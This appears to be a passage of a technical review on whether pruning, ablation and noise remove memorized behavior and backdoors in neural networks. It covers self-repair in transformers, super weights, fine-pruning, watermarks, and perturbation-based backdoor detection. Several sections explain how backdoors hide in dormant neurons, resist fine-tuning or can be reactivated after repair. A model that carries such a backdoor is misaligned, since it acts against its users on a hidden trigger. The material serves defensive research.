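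These numbers are rough. Each rate comes from 5,000 sequences, so the figure for the smallest pruned model represents about eight recited sequences. The detailed results also give two different rates for the *unpruned* 410M model with 50-token prompts, 1.5% next to the results for lighter pruning and 0.5% next to those for heavier pruning. This gap is as large as the reported effect of pruning that model, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

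Perplexity was also the only measure of general ability, and a badly damaged model can still have good perplexity. The study is reasonable evidence that pruning reduces recitation, but it can't show that recitation fails before other behaviors that require equally long and exact answers.

### Memorized errors that depend on reasoning

All of these edits would work best if memorized and general behavior used different parts of the network. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that the two can overlap heavily. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and gave 5% of the training examples a random wrong answer. The models learned to reproduce these answers while still answering new questions correctly.

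In the addition task, the model at first gave the right answer to the corrupted examples. For 3012 + 2473 it predicted 5485, although its training data gave 7143, and it switched to the memorized answer later. After the switch, it still computed the correct answer before the last layer. When Du and colleagues decoded the activations in the second-to-last layer, they found the first digit of the true sum in about half of the corrupted examples and the first digit of the memorized answer in only about a tenth. In the last layer, they found the memorized digit in almost all of them.

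The question about Adam allows a more direct test. To answer it by reasoning, a model must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush. A model that had stored the final name wouldn't need to identify Drew. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the information about the intermediate person from the activations, the model became substantially less likely to give its memorized wrong answers. Correct answers to new questions fell even more.

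Targeted ablation could reverse the expected order of failure. In the two-step questions, removing the attention heads that carry out the reasoning harmed correct answers more than memorized ones. The order also depended on which heads Du and colleagues removed. Ablating the heads that read the thousands digits harmed correct answers more, while ablating those that read the hundreds digits harmed memorized answers more.

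They also looked at how the addition model stored an exception. The model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. As the model memorized the error, this neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other problems changed little.

This suggests that a network can store an exception as a small adjustment to machinery it already uses. Damaging that machinery then harms both behaviors, while damaging only the adjustment would remove just the error. Du and colleagues came close to removing only the errors by replacing the activations in a later layer with those from a version of the model saved before it had memorized them. Memorized answers mostly disappeared, and performance on new problems barely changed. This method requires the earlier version, so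 an auditor who has only the finished model can't use it.

The models in these experiments were tiny, and their memorized answers contradicted a rule they had also learned. A recited passage doesn't contradict anything, so the overlap may take a different form there. But the experiments do show that memorized behavior doesn't always sit in separate parts that an auditor can remove cleanly.

### Later layers that compensate

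An auditor who removes the right part can still get a misleading result. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input, so removing one part changes what the later parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays.

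For each attention layer, they measured its *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the logit fell. The logit usually fell by less than the direct effect because later layers changed their outputs in response. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and later MLP layers, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3.

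The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. An earlier study had attributed such backups to dropout during training, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss,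 so removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of the repair requires no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running total by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the divisor before ablation, S′ the divisor afterwards and D the change in the head's direct effect, then

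change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

With an original logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and D = −0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains perhaps 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank every time they replaced the head's output with zeros, but only 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output from other text.

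### Testing for hidden backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear example of hidden redundancy. In GPT-2, three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the right name in sentences with two named people. The gap between the right and wrong names' logits is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

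No test of single heads in the intact model can be sure to find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a head that does nothing. Their solution is to measure each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and to look for heads whose importance grows:

score = (effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

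This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads caused similar damage but gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the result wasn't just a reaction to any damage. The method's main limitation for an audit is that someone must already know which heads to remove first.

### Backup or counterweight

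Researchers disagree about why models compensate for ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one: the compensating parts already counteract the signal in the intact model, and this opposition eases when ablation removes the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four chat models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal λ in steps rather than only deleting them. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 its value favors neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would take for the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution of each of 81 later neurons and directions to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution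 followed a sloping straight line, and 52 of these opposed the signal. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a jump.

The same scale shows how much the choice of constant matters in an ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 5. Fixing the neuron at zero puts it at λ = −1.67, well past the value for the false statement. An auditor who did this to remove the neuron's influence would instead push the model toward "false".

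The evidence is strongest for this one kind of task, and the weights of the 81 candidates already favored or suppressed words about truth. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same law. Other mechanisms therefore remain possible, including the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe.

On both accounts, a behavior that survives a damage test may still depend heavily on the removed part in normal use, because later layers may have compensated for the loss. These experiments didn't compare recited text with reasoning, so they don't show whether compensation protects one more than the other.

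### Single weights that wreck a model

The opposite error is to mistake a general collapse for the loss of one behavior. Silencing 90 chosen neurons destroyed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and some models depend even more heavily on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero with removing 7,000 other unusually large weights.

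| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| one super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |

A super weight usually lies in an early MLP layer, where it multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one. Later layers carry this activation forward unchanged, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight makes the model assign more probability to common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at only 9%. Restoring only the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list.

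Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the published positions. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models they removed the largest weights, which had no measurable effect. This shows that size is a poor way to find super weights. Those models may still have some, because Yu and colleagues had searched for spikes in the activations instead of large weights.

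Architecture may matter too. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested several of these models and found that only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently after losing its candidate super weights. The weights responsible were in three subnetworks that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical.

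Damage to super weights could easily distort a comparison between recitation and reasoning. With its perplexity at 42,024, OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on a set of four-option science questions, down from 73.3%, because choosing the most likely of four given answers is much easier than writing text. Wesel saw the same pattern in Qwen3-MoE, which scored above chance on MMLU while producing gibberish. A model in this state would almost certainly fail to recite any passage. An auditor who tested recitation with written answers and reasoning with multiple choice could wrongly conclude that the damage had removed memorized text and spared reasoning, when it had broken the model's ability to write.

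This probably doesn't explain the results of Merullo and colleagues, because their edited model still wrote coherent text and worked through problems step by step. They also edited different matrices from those where Yu and colleagues found super weights.

Random damage can hit a super weight. If a model has three and an auditor zeroes 5% of all weights at random, the probability of removing at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A run that removes one could collapse for a reason unrelated to the behavior under test. Pruning the smallest weights largely avoids the problem, because super weights are usually among the larger ones.

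## Pruning dormant neurons to remove a backdoor

An attacker who poisons a classifier's training data gives the network a second rule to learn, usually to assign the attacker's chosen label to any image containing the trigger. Unlike a memorized wrong label, this rule also works on new images. The rule takes few bits to describe, so the argument that memorization uses up a network's capacity is no reason to expect a backdoor to fail early when the network is damaged.

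Networks often learn such a rule quickly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of many attacks and defenses on image classifiers, tracked the training loss under three of the attacks. The loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, whereas the networks that Maini and colleagues studied learned random wrong labels late. Under BadNets, an early attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, the loss did not fall faster on poisoned images. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because random alterations to the training images sometimes spoil the patch.

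Training also favors solutions in which the trigger rule doesn't interfere with clean images, since interference would raise the loss on them. One such solution uses neurons that are *dormant* on clean images, meaning they output zero unless the trigger is present. Most networks have enough spare neurons for this. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −5, clean images add between 0 and 3, and the trigger adds another 8. On clean images the total is at most −2, so the neuron outputs zero. With the trigger the total is between 3 and 6, and the neuron outputs that total.

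### The fine-pruning algorithm

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed removing these neurons. They consider a user who pays an outside company to train a network and gets back one that may contain a backdoor. The user has some clean images but doesn't know the trigger. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A neuron here is a whole feature map.)
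2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on the clean images. Keep removing the next quietest neuron until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it a little further on clean images.

Pruning has roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered images activate, which changes neither attack success nor clean accuracy. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and attack success falls while clean accuracy stays level. Finally, it removes neurons the network needs to classify clean images, and clean accuracy falls too.

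Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 60 are idle, ten serve the backdoor and 30 serve clean images. Removing the 70 neurons that are least active on clean images destroys the backdoor and leaves the clean behavior intact. Removing 70 at random takes, on average, seven of the backdoor's ten neurons and 21 of the 30 that serve clean images, so both behaviors lose the same share of their neurons. The backdoor is brittle in this example only because the algorithm targets the least active neurons.

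A neuron that matters for a rare class can also have a low average activation. One that outputs 5 on 1% of the images and zero on the rest has an average of 0.05, so the algorithm removes it before a neuron that outputs 0.1 on every image.

### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

Fine-tuning is a simpler defense, but it may leave dormant neurons untouched. Let a ReLU receive inputs xᵢ through weights wᵢ, with total input z and output a. The slope of the loss L with respect to each incoming weight is

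∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂a) × xᵢ if z > 0, and 0 if z < 0

The slope for each outgoing weight is proportional to a, which is also zero when z is negative. If z is negative on every clean image, the slopes computed from clean images are therefore zero for every weight into or out of the neuron. The backdoor can stay in place while training changes the rest of the network.

Pruning removes the dormant neurons, and fine-tuning then restores accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor that uses the same neurons as clean behavior, because clean images activate those neurons and so fine-tuning changes their weights.

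### Faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three networks with different backdoors:

- The face network recognized 1,283 people. Anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses became one chosen person.
- The speech network recognized spoken digits. A noise pattern made it answer with the next digit, so that "three" became "four".
- The traffic-sign network distinguished stop, speed-limit and warning signs. A Post-it note made it choose either of the two wrong types.

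| Network | Measure | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | clean accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| | attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | clean accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| | attack success | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | clean accuracy | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| | attack success | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Pruning without fine-tuning, stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, left the attack success rate at 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point, so the backdoors tolerated less of this pruning than the network's normal behavior did.

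The speech and traffic-sign results fit the dormant-neuron explanation. The face result fits less well, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor. Perhaps the backdoor's neurons had low average activations but still responded to some clean images, or perhaps fine-tuning changed the earlier layers that feed them.

The 29% attack success rate left in the traffic-sign network is hard to compare with the other figures. That attack only had to cause an error, so Liu and colleagues defined its success as 1 − (accuracy with the trigger ÷ clean accuracy). With a clean accuracy of 87.3%, a score of 28.8% means the repaired network classified about 62% of the signs with notes correctly, up from less than 1% before the repair. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor, since a network without one might also misread some signs with a note stuck on them.

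### Repair without diagnosis

Measuring attack success requires triggered images, so a defender without the trigger can't watch it fall during pruning. The defender sees only clean accuracy, which stays level for a long time and then drops, as it does in ordinary networks. The defender therefore can't tell when the backdoor failed, or whether there was one, and has to prune as far as clean accuracy allows.

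Clean accuracy would still help identify backdoored networks if fine-pruning affected them differently from clean ones. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 using the software of Wu and colleagues. Each backdoored network had a *twin* trained with the same settings and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. In the BadNets experiments, fine-pruning lowered the twins' clean accuracy by an average of 1.05 percentage points but raised the backdoored networks' by 0.22, so a gain in accuracy looks like a sign of a backdoor.

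A rise in accuracy after fine-pruning isn't a reliable sign of a backdoor. The WaNet attack uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, and the benchmark's settings for it never lower the learning rate during training, which leaves the networks less accurate than they could be. With those settings, fine-pruning raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by 1.68 points, although they had no working backdoor. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, fine-pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.86 points. A defender who saw the first result could easily have mistaken poor training for an attack.

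Another possible clue is which class loses the most accuracy after pruning. A backdoor pushes images toward the attacker's target class, so removing it might also damage that class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared each class's accuracy before and after repair on three datasets. After fine-pruning, the target class had the largest loss in only three of 27 runs, all on CIFAR-10. It had the largest loss in 15 of 27 runs after adversarial neuron pruning, a later method that chooses neurons by their sensitivity to small changes. The strength of the clue therefore depends on how researchers choose the neurons to remove, and it is weak for fine-pruning.

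### Neurons with two roles

Fine-pruning works best when clean and backdoor behavior use different neurons. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested this in ResNet-18 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor. For each filter, they measured two changes in loss:

- clean loss change = loss on clean images without the filter − loss with it
- backdoor loss change = loss on triggered images, scored against the attacker's label, without the filter − loss with it

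If removing a filter changes the backdoor loss a lot and the clean loss only a little, the filter supports the backdoor. The opposite pattern means it supports clean behavior. Removing some filters had little effect on either loss. Removing others raised both, so pruning them would weaken the backdoor but also reduce clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues also found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to clean accuracy. A test that uses ordinary compression, which prunes the smallest filters first, would therefore tend to remove clean filters before equally important backdoor ones. Some newer attacks produce backdoor filters with smaller weights, though, so this order doesn't always hold.

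One test uses the link between a filter's size and its importance to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It first measures the rank correlation between each filter's size and the change in loss on clean images when that filter is removed. It then trains the network to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the weights that serve clean behavior, and measures the correlation again. The correlation should survive in a clean network, where these weights shrink at about the same rate, but weaken in a backdoored one, where the backdoor's weights shrink more slowly. The test compares the two measurements by dividing the second correlation by the first. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.83, and if it falls to 0.2, the ratio is 0.33. A defender would still need networks of known history to decide what ratio is suspicious.

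Liu and colleagues themselves showed that an attacker can deliberately make clean and backdoor behavior use the same neurons, so that pruning harms both.

A backdoor can also share neurons with normal behavior without the attacker planning it. *Clean-label* attacks leave the labels of poisoned images correct. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) examines one in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. In three of the experiments, pruning neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by four points left attack success unchanged. The two largest drops in attack success were 25 and 28 points, but they varied too much between runs to count as a consistent effect. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already used for clean inputs. These experiments omitted the final fine-tuning, so they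 test only the pruning half of the method.

Adding noise to the weights doesn't depend on finding quiet neurons, but small amounts would probably harm some backdoors before clean behavior and others after it. Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this by measuring the curvature of the loss separately on clean and triggered images. For some triggers, including several that stay the same on every image, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones. For WaNet, BadNets and some triggers that vary from image to image, the loss on triggered images could be very sharp. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained backdoors into flat regions and found that they resisted removal by fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise before fine-tuning, since enough noise must erase any backdoor,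 but they left open how much it would take.

### Fine-pruning in recent benchmarks

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that fine-pruning was the third most used baseline. Its reported results depend heavily on the trigger, how the network was trained and the method used to choose how much to prune.

The most favorable recent figures come from Song and colleagues. They tried several pruning settings for each network and kept the one with the highest clean accuracy among those that reduced attack success to 10% or less. The table gives averages over three repairs. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs, and Input-Aware is an attack that generates a different trigger for each image.

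| Dataset | Attack | Attack success after fine-pruning | Change in overall clean accuracy (points) | Largest loss in any one class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 2.2% | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 6.2% | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 7.4% | +2.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 3.7% | −0.6 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 6.0% | −1.1 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | 8.4% | +5.2 | 9.7 |
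| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.0% | +0.9 | 10.7 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 5.3% | +1.3 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | 0.4% | +1.8 | 14.4 |

The low attack success is partly due to the selection, which a defender couldn't do without the trigger. Accuracy on one CIFAR-100 class fell 16 points after the BadNets repair, although overall accuracy fell only about half a point. Removing dormant neurons used for only one class could contribute to such losses, but it probably isn't the main cause, because the worst class lost 13.7 points after fine-tuning without pruning. Some of the loss in the worst of the 100 classes is also likely due to chance, since each class has only 100 test images.

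Xu and colleagues used fixed settings instead, and their results were much more uneven. Fine-pruning cut BadNets' attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 networks they trained. They also tried fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD (which trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself) on four other attacks, but only one of the 69 attempts succeeded. All four attacks spread their triggers over the whole image, for example by blending in a faint second picture. This can't fully explain the failures, because WaNet's trigger also covers the whole image and the same three methods removed it in 21 of 24 cases.

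Whether a backdoor survives repair depends on how the network was trained as well as on the attack. With the same trigger and defenses, the three methods removed BadNets in all 33 cases when the learning rate fell during training, but in only 15 when it was constant.

Wu and colleagues found that as the share of poisoned training images grew, attack success after fine-pruning first rose and then often fell sharply, so a heavily poisoned network can be easier to repair than a lightly poisoned one. To find out why, they examined fine-tuning under one attack. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so there was little error for fine-tuning to correct by changing the weights. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more.

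Newer pruning methods choose neurons in other ways, but Wu and colleagues found three of them very sensitive to their settings. The benchmark often uses attack success to choose these settings. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, adversarial neuron pruning lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by an average of 2.5 points with that information and 6.4 points without it. Reconstructive neuron pruning left 23 of 60 twins within a point of their original accuracy but lowered the accuracy of 11 others by more than 20 points. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss how a defense affects clean models, so such damage to networks without a backdoor is easy to overlook.

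On harder tasks, pruning may be less able to remove a backdoor without ruining the network. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for networks that locate objects in photographs, no pruning level gave an acceptable balance between removing the backdoor and keeping the network useful. In three of the networks, attack success fell below 50% only after pruning more than 50% to 70%, by which point ordinary detection had collapsed. More pruning raised the success of attacks meant to make objects disappear, presumably because a badly damaged detector misses objects anyway. Counting missed objects therefore can't separate the backdoor's effect from the damage.

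Most of the evidence comes from tests on small images. About 73% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. They also ran 15 defenses, and on ImageNet most of those that had worked on small images either left the backdoor in place or ruined accuracy on clean inputs. They did not test fine-pruning, so its performance on ImageNet remains uncertain.

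### Watermarks that survive pruning

Some developers plant backdoors in their own networks to prove ownership. They train the network to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, then test suspected copies on those inputs. A thief may prune or fine-tune a copy, so developers design this harmless backdoor, called a *watermark*, to tolerate such damage.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) describes a watermark that relies on the same features as the network's normal task. The watermark is meant to survive when a thief copies the network by training a new one on its outputs. Pruning the new network didn't remove the watermark. In the case most favorable to the thief, fine-pruning cut the watermark's success to about 20% before the network became less useful. The thief fine-tuned on images labeled by the watermarked network, so the data contained information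 about the watermark and wasn't clean in the usual sense.

A watermark can still prove who owns a network when only 20% of its secret inputs produce the owner's chosen answer. Suppose unrelated networks give that answer to 10% of the secret inputs. The chance that one of them would give it to 20 or more out of 100 is only about 0.2%. So an owner could call a watermark intact at the same success rate at which a security engineer might call a backdoor mostly removed. A claim that a planted behavior survived pruning therefore needs a success rate and a comparison with networks that never had the behavior.

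Further training can restore a weakened watermark. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), pruning lowered both normal accuracy and watermark accuracy, and fine-tuning restored both. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found that training on the original training data could restore watermarks that fine-tuning had weakened, without showing the network any of the secret inputs, as long as fine-tuning hadn't moved the weights too far.

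*Neural Network Laundering* (2020) reports methods that remove watermarks able to withstand ordinary pruning and retraining. But if a watermark returns without its secret inputs, it wasn't fully erased. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) finds that features of a malicious backdoor can also remain in a network after a defense has brought attack success close to zero, and that attackers may be able to reactivate them.

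## Perturbing neurons to expose a backdoor's target

Unlike fine-pruning, some kinds of damage can help a defender tell whether a network has a backdoor. They make a backdoored classifier assign the attacker's chosen class to ordinary images, so even without the trigger, the defender can look for one class that becomes suspiciously common.

### The worst small change to every neuron

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturb every neuron by changing its incoming weights w to (1 + δ)w and its bias b to (1 + ξ)b, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε. They search for the values of δ and ξ, across all neurons at once, that most increase the loss on clean images.

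One experiment perturbed neurons in three ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two with backdoors targeting class 0. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of class 0.

The dormant neuron described earlier shows how this can happen. It has a bias of −5, and clean images add at most 3. With ε = 0.4, the search can shrink the bias to −3 and raise the clean images' maximum contribution to 4.2. The total is then 1.2, so the neuron fires without the trigger. An inactive neuron has no gradient, so the search might never find this change if it started from the original weights. It starts from random values of δ and ξ instead, and about one random start in 13 would activate this neuron on the images that stimulate it most.

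### Pruning the sensitive neurons

Adversarial neuron pruning uses this sensitivity to choose which neurons to remove. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's incoming weights, and looks for the masks that minimize

α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean images after the worst perturbation)

Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so most of the emphasis is on withstanding the perturbation. The algorithm has four steps:

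1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Draw random perturbations, move them one step in the direction that raises the loss, and trim them to the limit ε.
3. Adjust the masks slightly to lower the combined loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times, then remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to fit. The main experiments used 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and no fine-tuning. The table compares the results with those of fine-pruning on the same 500 images.

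| Attack | Attack success before | After fine-pruning | After adversarial neuron pruning | Clean accuracy before and after adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 93.7%, 90.2% |
| Blend (a faint second picture) | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 94.8%, 93.4% |
| Input-Aware, one target | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 93.9%, 92.6% |
| Input-Aware, a target for each class | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% | 94.1%, 92.8% |
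| Clean-label, altered images | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 93.8%, 92.7% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 93.6%, 93.4% |

A more thorough search can make the repair worse. Against Blend with ε = 0.4, attack success fell to 0.5% when step 2 moved the perturbations once, but only to 31% when it moved them ten times. With such strong perturbations, neurons unrelated to the backdoor also look sensitive. With ε = 0.1, ten moves worked better than one, leaving attack success at 0.9% rather than 65%. A defender without the trigger can't tell which setting worked.

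The method also did less well when another group tested it. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it with its default settings and found that the Blend attack still succeeded 97% of the time, although the method removed the BadNets backdoor. They don't explain the difference.

*BAN* also uses the perturbation to detect backdoors. Results from the perturbation alone varied widely between searches, so Xu, Liu and colleagues added a second search, which separates the features entering the last layer into those needed for correct answers and the rest. The detector then classifies clean images using only the rest, with the neurons perturbed, and flags the network if one class dominates. In a small four-layer network with a BadNets backdoor, this assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class. It assigned only 419 to that class in the same kind of network without a backdoor, close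 to the 500 expected from an even split.

### Titration with noisy images

Random noise can produce a similar effect without any search. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, added Gaussian noise to the input images and left the network itself alone. They borrowed the idea of titration from chemistry, where one adds a solution little by little and watches for a reaction. Their titration score is

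T = (number of noisy images that the network classifies with confidence above γ) / (number of noisy images)

The titration curve plots T against the standard deviation of the noise, σ. It rose slowly in clean networks but usually rose quickly toward 1 in backdoored ones. The outputs of a small network help explain the difference. As the noise increased, the target class acted as a *sink*: images from other classes drifted into it, and the network classified them there with high confidence.

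The table gives T for γ = 0.95 and backdoors triggered by a small square.

| Network and dataset | σ | Clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

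These scores came from inputs of pure noise, so the test needs no data, and each score took less than two seconds to compute. But each row has only one clean network, and Erichson and colleagues picked σ after seeing where the clean and backdoored curves differed. An auditor with a single unfamiliar network can't make that comparison. The score also counts confident answers without checking whether they agree, so a clean network that is overconfident about noise could fail. A clean ResNet-18's curve rose faster early in training than later, so a poorly trained network could also look backdoored.

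### Noise after every activation

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, put the noise inside the network. In each layer, they replace the activation φ(z) with

φ(z) + σξ

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise for every unit. The noisy activations then pass to the next layer, which adds noise of its own. The image and the weights stay fixed. They usually run the same image through the network 1,000 times and record how often each class wins.

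They prove that the activations in every layer of a ReLU network are the sum of two parts:

noisy activations = σv + r

The vector v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the image. The remainder r depends on the image, but its size stays below a fixed limit however large σ becomes.

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, v is the noise and r is the ordinary activation. A ReLU in a later layer receives σa + d, where σa comes from the noise and d from the remainder and the bias. Its output is σ × relu(a) plus a correction of size at most |d|. For example, if σ = 10, a = 2 and d = −3, the output is 17, which is 20 − 3. Each layer's weights can enlarge the remainder only by a fixed factor, so it doesn't grow with σ.

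Suppose one draw of the noise adds σ to the score for "frog" and 0.4σ to the score for "truck", while the image adds 3 to "truck". At σ = 1 the scores are 1 and 3.4, and the network answers "truck". At σ = 10 they are 10 and 7, and it answers "frog". If no image can add or subtract more than 3, the network answers "frog" for every image on this draw once σ exceeds 10. In general, the image no longer affects the answer when σ > 2C/m, where C is the most that an image and the biases can add or subtract and m is the gap between the two highest scores in Uv (U being the last layer's weights). Another draw may favor another class. Over many draws, the distribution of answers therefore depends on the network but not on the image.

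### Collapse onto the target

The proof doesn't establish what this distribution looks like. In experiments, Ren and colleagues found that clean networks spread their answers over many classes, while backdoored networks gave the attacker's class on the vast majority of runs. This held for five attacks, including BadNets, Blend and Input-Aware, and three combinations of architecture and dataset. They measured the spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all classes are equally common. A ten-class network that gives one class 91% of the time and each of the others 1% scores about 0.22. The backdoored networks scored close to zero on average.

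Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, offer an explanation for why perturbed networks tend to predict the backdoor's target class. During poisoned training, every triggered image increases the target class's weights or bias in the last layer. Suppose noise sets that layer's 512 inputs to random values between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. If the target's weights are on average only 0.01 higher than another class's, its score is 512 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.56 higher, which makes it about 13 times as probable as the other class.

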